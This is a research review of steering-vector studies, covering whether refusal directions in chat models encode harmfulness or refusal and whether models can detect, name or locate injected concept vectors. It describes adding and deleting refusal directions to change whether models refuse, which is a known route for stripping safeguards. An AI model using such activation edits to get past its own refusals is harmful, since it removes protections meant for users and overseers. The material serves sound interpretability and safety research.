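Refusal vectors can confound refusal with harmfulness. For example, the refusal direction in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) is the difference in means between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. If the model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, the direction could equally represent harmfulness.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the first position, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests,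 while at the second they resembled those for other requests that it answered. The activations for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other refused requests at the second.

In Llama 2, a harmfulness direction taken from the first position and a refusal direction taken from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so an increase in refusals doesn't reveal which of the two a vector represents.

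Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question to ask whether a user's request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model outputs "No". Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model outputs "Certainly". In the team's example, adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", even though "No" here means that the request is harmless.

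The harmfulness direction provides some of the best evidence that steering vectors can capture concepts. It makes the model decline an ordinary request but say "Certainly" when asked about harm. Neither a fixed preference for refusal words nor one for "Certainly" would explain both effects. The refusal direction behaves much more as if it only shifts word preferences. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that saying "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may mediate refusal in a shallow way, "by directly eliciting refusal tokens from the model".

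Harmfulness may not be a single direction either, as the team found that its direction varied between categories of risk. A direction for harmful content can also change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added one to Gemma-2-9B-IT as it responded to questions about itself that it was already refusing to answer. Words about content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same length. The model may have started treating the questions as harmful, or the vector may only have made those words more likely.

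A harmfulness direction taken from one token position can partly reflect which token is there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed such a direction at the last token of the request for each of 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained how far prompts lay along the direction. The direction also carried some other information, because models with the same training still largely agreed about prompts that ended in the same token.

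### Rechecking the result with matched lengths

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the question about harm on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a second test on Llama, which matched the lengths of the vectors and included a random direction, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed the model slightly towards judging requests safe. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on Qwen.

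An earlier test that used the raw difference in means found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson also attributes to vector length. The failure on Llama doesn't overturn the original study, which used other models, but it makes the result less general than it first seemed. The 33 per cent on Qwen is convincing only if random vectors of the same length don't also match it.

The geometric separation held up better. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction computed at the request had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to the refusal direction computed at a later position. But a refusal direction computed at the request had a similarity of 0.977 to the harmfulness direction, after rescaling each coordinate by its usual spread. The two directions are nearly the same at that position because the examples used to compute them overlap.

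Deleting a refusal direction may not reduce refusals, even when the direction comes from the right position. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson deleted one from the activations at layer 16 while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78, because the model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Deleting five random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction clearly affects whether this model refuses, but deleting it at that layer does not simply turn refusal off.

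## Can a model notice an added concept, or does it only say the favoured word?

On either reading, a steering vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread. Researchers can also ask the model whether anything has changed. In concept injection, they add the vector for a word such as "bread" and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A vector that only favours "bread" would help with the second question, because it raises the score of the right word after "The thought is about". It would give the model no reason to answer "yes" to the first. ("Detect" here means only that the model's answer depends on whether a vector is present.)

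If a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a concept was added, that would show that the vector does more than promote its word, but the model could give that answer without any information about which concept it was. Naming the concept depends on the vector's content, but a vector that only promoted the word would also lead the model to name it. The most useful evidence would be a model identifying the concept in a way that a higher score for the word can't explain.

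### Detection before naming

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the first of these experiments, which Anthropic ran on its Claude models and published in 2025. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of its answer.

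A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases where a model writes an out-of-place word and then infers from its own text that something is wrong. This happened in one trial, when Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

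At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Without a vector, none of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Some failures were what we would expect if vectors only shift word preferences. With the vector for "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

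A model inclined to write about oceans might say "yes" because that lets it mention them. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

However, detection doesn't seem to require a meaningful vector. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, although these had to be about four times as long as the usual concept vectors. Reversed concept vectors, at twice the usual strength, worked about as well as the originals. The words the model named in these trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern.

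### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures detection and naming separately in Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers added a vector for one of 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injected thought in 38.2 per cent of trials on average. It never did so without a vector. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and never detected 63. To measure naming alone, the researchers began the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish. It named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 concepts.

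Detection worked best when the researchers added the vector in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers, as expected if naming depends on promoting the word directly. Detection and naming also rely on largely different parts of the network. The researchers found 200 MLP features that promote "No", many of which become less active when a vector is present. Restoring these features to their values without a vector cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, but naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

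The vectors' word scores predicted detection poorly. How strongly a vector favoured its concept's name under the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.37 with how often the model detected it, and the vector's highest score for any token had a correlation of 0.09. Rotating undetected vectors towards the nearest output directions didn't make the model detect them. Detection in Gemma is therefore not just a side effect of strongly favouring a word.

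### A push towards "yes"

The main objection is that steering may make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this effect explained all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. They added concept vectors to the tokens of one sentence, asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and measured the logit of "yes" minus that of "no". With the strongest vectors at the first layer, the difference rose by 3.19, and the model appeared to detect 97.3 per cent of injections after they corrected for its usual preference for "no".

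The team then added the same vectors and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. From layer 8 on, the vectors made "yes" slightly less likely, again by the same amount for both. A fixed list of word scores would produce this pattern, although the vector was added to an earlier sentence and could affect the answer only through attention.

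Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But counting answers can miss a general push toward "yes", because raising the score of "yes" on every question changes the answer only where that score was already almost as high as the score of "no". A better control uses questions that the model is less sure about, or that resemble the question about injection.

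Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used questions of the first kind in *Latent Introspection*. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through the keys and values stored from that exchange. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection could work, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the shift was larger on the confusing questions than on the question about injection.

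Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions of the second kind, with 821 concepts in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Steering barely changed the models' responses to most questions whose correct answer is plainly "no". The logit lens showed that, inside both models, steering mostly made "yes" less likely on these questions but more likely on the question about injected thoughts, even in trials where the model then denied detecting one. These results count against the idea that steering pushes these larger models uniformly towards "yes".

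The questions that resembled the original gave a less favourable result. When a prompt said that a researcher might make Qwen feel that it had hands, Qwen claimed to feel them in 29 per cent of trials at layer 30 and the highest strength. In 16.3 per cent, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the steered models were also as likely to report an injection in another model described in a transcript as in themselves. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where reports about the model itself were clearly more common. In an earlier version of the paper, they treated this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in this argument, because long prompts about the model itself also lowered the rate of detection.

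Two further results in Gemma are hard to explain as a push towards "yes". The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. The researchers also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and steered with the difference in both directions. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed towards "yes", at most one of the two directions could trigger it. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both directions triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of cases.

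### Asking where the vector is

A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model choose between several positions. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence had the injected thought. At the best setting, the model was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger vector with up to 83 per cent accuracy. So the model that failed the yes-or-no test had usable information about the vector, but only when the team added the vector in the early layers.

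In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the option "none" and scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right one of ten positions in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below 10 per cent. Accuracy was also low when the team put the concept word at a position without adding a vector, so the models were not just pointing to a word that seemed out of place. The team used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so these figures describe favourable cases. False alarms were common under some conditions. When the team labelled the positions with digits in random order, Llama chose "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without a vector.

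*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability to notice internal changes in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models' reports separated real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. Probes trained on the activations of two of the models did so with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, so the information was present but did not reach the answer. Ferrara's changes included edits to attention heads, which need not represent any concept, and the study did not select the concepts that models found easiest. These differences may explain much of the disagreement with Zou and colleagues.

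Even within one model, success depends heavily on the layer and strength used. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama always located the right sentence out of ten at some settings, but averaged only 16.8 per cent across all layers and strengths. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama on this task raised its average from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent.

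Therefore, only the findings on locating a vector and some of the yes-or-no results in larger models hold up against the objection. They show that a vector can do more than promote its word, but a model could locate the disturbance a vector causes without representing the vector's concept.

### Guessing "apple"

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models often detected an added vector without identifying its concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9 per cent of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on the concept, since otherwise the wrong guesses should resemble the right answer. Their grading weakens this argument because it counted any related word as correct, which left only unrelated words among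 the wrong guesses. But the models rarely got close even by this standard, so the conclusion is probably right for most trials.

The correct guesses also seem to come partly from the vector favouring a word. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, possibly because the vector took time to displace "apple". When steering stopped at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if the vector had been added in layer 50 or later. Stopping it made no significant difference for layers 20 to 40, so naming the concept in those cases doesn't require the vector to keep favouring the word while the model writes.

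Lindsey found further evidence that the effect depends on the question. He added the vector for an unrelated word while Claude models read a sentence. The models could name the word when asked what they were thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence when asked to. A constant preference for the word would have tended to make it appear in both answers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues went further by asking for a number instead of the word. Their prompt listed nine concepts in varying order, and the model had to give the number of the one the researchers had injected earlier. A vector that only makes the word "death" more likely would not be expected to make "4" more likely too. With the best of 24 prompts, the model gave most of its probability to the right number for several concepts, including programming (99.9 per cent), death (89) and truth (86), though it never identified bread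 or cats. Overall, its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept.

These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62 of 64. The signal weakened before the output, so the figures overstate how well the model would have answered. An attention head might also have matched a favoured word to the same word in the list and copied its number. The result could still come from a word preference that later layers use, though not from a fixed list of word scores.

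### Training models to report steering

Training makes both detection and naming much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. After training, the best model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, detected 95.5 per cent of the new vectors, up from 7.9 per cent, and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms. Rivera and Africa added each vector only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had to retain the concept until it wrote the name.

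In Gemma 2 9B, one of the other models, the researchers tested whether the vector's content mattered. The model rejected 94 per cent of random vectors, but it had been trained to reject them. When the prompt suggested a different concept, the model still named the injected one 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 70 per cent when earlier text had drawn attention to the other concept.

Rivera and Africa also tried vectors computed by other methods and scaled to the same length. The model detected 64 to 96 per cent of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the kind used in training. It detected at most 9 per cent of those with a similarity below 0.3, even though they were meant to capture the same concepts. The fine-tuned model apparently learned to recognise a family of directions. If it had learned to recognise the concepts themselves, it should have detected more of the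 dissimilar vectors, unless those vectors captured the concepts badly.

The model's success at naming new concepts is more interesting, because training never linked their directions to their names. The model must have used a connection it already had, either from the direction to the concept or just from the direction to the word. Researchers could test which by projecting the word's output direction and its Jacobian-lens direction out of the vector, then asking the model to choose a description of the concept from a numbered list that doesn't contain the word.
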